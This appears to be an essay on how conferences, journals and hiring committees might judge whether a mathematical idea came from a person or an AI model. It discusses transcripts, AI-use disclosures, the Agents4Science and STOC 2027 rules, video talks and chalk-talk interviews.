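The most direct evidence is a transcript of the conversation with the model. The key idea probably came from a person if their message contains it and nothing earlier in the conversation suggested it. It did not come from them if the model proposed it and they only replied "go on".

Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, wants mathematicians to publish much more of this record. Saying that a model proved a lemma gives credit but doesn't describe a method. Huiberts wants papers to report how often the authors prompted each model, how many sessions produced the key ideas, what strategies or papers the authors suggested, what the work cost, and all the raw transcripts. Usually only the person who ran the model can supply this information. Nobody can repeat the sessions fairly once the paper is public, because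 newer models may have learned the answer from it.

The success rates would be especially useful. If a model never finds the key idea in 20 sessions when it knows only the problem, but finds it in 12 of 20 after the person adds one sentence, that sentence clearly mattered. If the model finds the idea in 15 of 20 sessions without help, the project hardly needed the sentence. But 20 failures in 20 sessions are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, so a patient user might have got the idea without the sentence by trying again.

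In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Like the test by Sharma and colleagues, this method can show what people still add, but not who had the idea.

An old note that contains the key idea, such as one dated 2015, is strong evidence of who contributed it. A note from last month proves only that the text existed by then.

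Records that nobody meant as evidence can also show where an idea came from. Huiberts describes a new program for solving optimisation problems that its developer advertised as "written from scratch". Comments Claude left in the code showed that it had used two existing programs as a direct reference.

A careful cheat would not leave such traces. Someone can get an idea from a model in one account, then type it into a new session in another as their own. The second transcript would be genuine and complete, but misleading about where the idea came from. Rejected ideas are just as easy to fake, since a model can write ten plausible dead ends in a minute. Honest records have gaps too, because mathematicians often think on walks or in the shower, as Huiberts points out.

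### Statements of the human and AI share

Authors can also declare who did what. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required AI to be the primary author of every paper and allowed people as co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) explains that authors had to report how much of the work was done by people and how much by AI at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. The categories were at least 95% human, 50 to 95% human, 50 to 95% AI, and at least 95% AI.

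| What the authors declared | Complete submissions (253) | Accepted papers (48) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% AI at all four stages | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Mostly AI at all four stages | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Authors reported more human involvement in the hypothesis and design than in the analysis and writing. Bianchi and colleagues also suggest that better papers tended to have more human involvement, but the evidence for this is weak. The 14.9% is about seven papers. About 11 would be expected if AI involvement made no difference to acceptance, and chance could easily account for the gap.

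These figures are the authors' own estimates and may overstate the AI's share, because the conference required AI to lead the work. By contrast, Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argues that journals' bans on AI authors encourage people to hide or minimise what AI contributed.

Even an accurate percentage for each stage of the work may not show who contributed the idea. Someone who supplies only the key idea and leaves the rest to a pipeline does a tiny share of the work. For one of the three top papers at Agents4Science, ChatGPT suggested the idea. According to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025), Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, told ChatGPT about the kinds of problems her company deals with and asked it for paper ideas, one of which became the paper. Stating who proposed the question, the key idea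 and the decisive test would be more useful than giving a percentage for each stage.

Many mathematicians don't yet disclose whether they used AI. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, read 152 new preprints from one week in September 2026, in two areas of mathematics. In 55.9% of them, the authors made no statement about AI. In 3.9% they said they had used none, and in 34.9% they said they had used it for the mathematics itself. De Bie thinks the last figure is probably too low.

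A disclosure rule achieves little if nobody enforces it. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms that had such a rule. At least 12 of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. In one case, the authors admitted that they had never read their submission and were testing whether it could get past the referees. Kretschmer calls the rule so vague that it was "effectively useless" and says authors who broke it were rarely disciplined. Kretschmer still wants conferences to require more detailed disclosures.

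Whether authors disclose honestly also depends on their incentives. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, observes that authors have no reason to lie if disclosure doesn't affect acceptance, but asks what anyone should do with the information in that case. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects that once committees use disclosures to judge people, authors will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Disclosures are least reliable when a job depends on them, because a false statement takes only seconds to write.

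### The STOC 2027 rules

STOC (2026), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying out rules that demand more of authors than a statement. For its 2027 meeting:

- Each person may be an author of at most five submissions.
- All authors must be human, give their names and take responsibility for the paper.
- Every submission is public.
- Authors must disclose any substantial use of AI.
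- At least one author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

STOC's instructions require a video talk for each paper, and a paper without one counts as withdrawn. The presenter has to be visible. AI may help with the slides and editing, but may not give the talk. Only reviewers and the committee can see the video. They don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

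STOC's committee explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. It expected too many submissions to discuss properly, more mediocre papers, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results. The limit of five is meant to control the volume. Naming the authors makes them stand behind their work and makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. Public submission should discourage unfinished drafts, and lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. The video is mainly a check that the authors understand their result and can present it.

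The rules were not designed to find out who had the idea. A paper whose central argument came entirely from a model is acceptable if its authors disclose this, take responsibility for it and can explain it.

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without the new rules. In early November 2026, STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers. Submissions had therefore doubled despite the rules, though they might have risen even more without them. The videos were not yet due, so authors who could not explain their papers could still withdraw.

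### Understanding a result without having originated it

A person can learn to explain an idea that came from a model. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) describes how Harlev used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. After checking the proof, Harlev and an adviser spent three weeks refining it until they found what felt like the right central idea. That refinement was also a contribution. Harlev could probably give an excellent talk about the result, which would be good evidence of understanding but would not show who first found a proof.

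theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes Giovanni Mongardi's stronger version of this objection. Some people buy a finished paper and then learn its content, which everyone considers unacceptable. Others put a known question to a model, understand the answer and write it up, which some consider acceptable. Mongardi argues that nobody could tell the two apart. A transcript might, if it is honest, but an examination of the author's understanding would not.

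Such an examination still makes it harder to submit papers in bulk. If each paper takes three weeks to master, five would take 15 weeks, however quickly a pipeline wrote them. An author who can't explain why a key step works probably didn't think of it. A good explanation is weaker evidence that the author did, because they may have learned it afterwards.

Live questions are harder to prepare for than a recorded talk, which an author can rehearse from a script. The most useful questions cover the project's history as well as the proof, such as why the author chose this problem, what failed first, and what would change without one of the assumptions. Someone who did the work usually knows the answers already, while anyone else would have to study the paper and the failed attempts in the transcripts, which a diligent reader could do.

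### Three works and a chalk talk

Fortnow quotes a group of theory faculty who have proposed a similar approach for hiring. They recommend that committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onward, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier works. They also recommend testing more thoroughly than before how well candidates understand these works, for example in a "chalk talk" at the blackboard or in longer mathematical interviews.

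The July 2026 cutoff makes sense because older papers are less likely to contain ideas that came from a model. The limit of three papers removes the reward for a long publication list. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts reports that assessing people on a few chosen papers is already common in Europe, including at the main German and Dutch research funders. Huiberts argues that this practice encourages slow, careful work, but supports the claim with personal experience rather than a comparison of hiring outcomes.

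A candidate can still produce many papers and show only the best. If a pipeline has a 5% chance of writing an excellent paper on each run, 100 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least three excellent papers. The limit therefore depends on the second recommendation, the test of understanding, which has the weakness shown in Harlev's case.

### A record of choosing good questions

A university could judge whether someone will have good ideas by looking at whether their past questions proved fruitful. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends giving credit for new questions, conjectures and research directions, and less credit for being first to prove something that AI can prove with little work. Guo also lists the choice of problem among the contributions that deserve credit.

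A record of good questions is hard to fake because other people have to judge them worth pursuing, which can take years. But the record has to include the failures. If one question in ten turns out well by luck, someone who published ten has only about a 1% chance of four or more successes. Someone who published 100 would average about ten successes and could show only those. A dated public list of all the questions would prevent this.

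Swanson's proposals about Raynaud's syndrome and migraine are good evidence of this kind because they date from the 1980s. New records will be harder to interpret. Dolores-Cuenca (2026) warns in *A new type of paper mill* that someone could train a system to recognise important mathematical questions, generate them in bulk and pass them to other systems to solve. Even if those systems solved only a small share, the operator would have papers to sell along with a convincing record of good questions. One of the models that Hall and Myers tested already chose better questions than a leading political scientist, so this evidence may also become easier to produce.

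Such a record helps little in judging doctoral students, because it is too early to tell whether their questions were good ones. Research plans could partly replace it, since an interviewer can ask why each question matters. However, Harvard CMSA suggests that departments may want to accept research statements that leave out future plans during the current transition.

### Costs and evidence that the checks work

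At 25 minutes each, the 1,665 STOC videos would last about 700 hours. With one viewer per video, each of the 99 committee members would watch about seven hours, which is manageable. Longer interviews and close reading take much more time per person assessed, and Harvard CMSA acknowledges that its recommendations may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

The checks also affect some authors more than others. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) warns that the videos could disadvantage non-native English speakers and strengthen unconscious bias. The limit of five could hurt students whose adviser co-writes many papers. STOC ignores production quality and considers requests for exceptions, but reviewers can reject a sound paper for a poor talk, which makes the concern about language and bias more serious.

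There is hardly any evidence so far that these checks identify who had an idea. Agents4Science collected authors' statements but did not test them against logs. SODA's experience suggests that a vague, weakly enforced rule fails. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, and its committee plans to learn from the results. But it can't measure how well the videos reveal who had an idea unless it already knows who had the ideas in some of the papers. FOCS, STOC's sister conference, is still asking researchers what to change. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) is open until 4 January 2027.

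Researchers could test the checks with an experiment. They could recruit some people who had solved a problem themselves and others who had been given a model's solution and three weeks to study it. Examiners who did not know which group each person was in would question everyone, read their records and guess who had originated the idea. Some people in the second group should be allowed to fake their records, as a dishonest candidate would.
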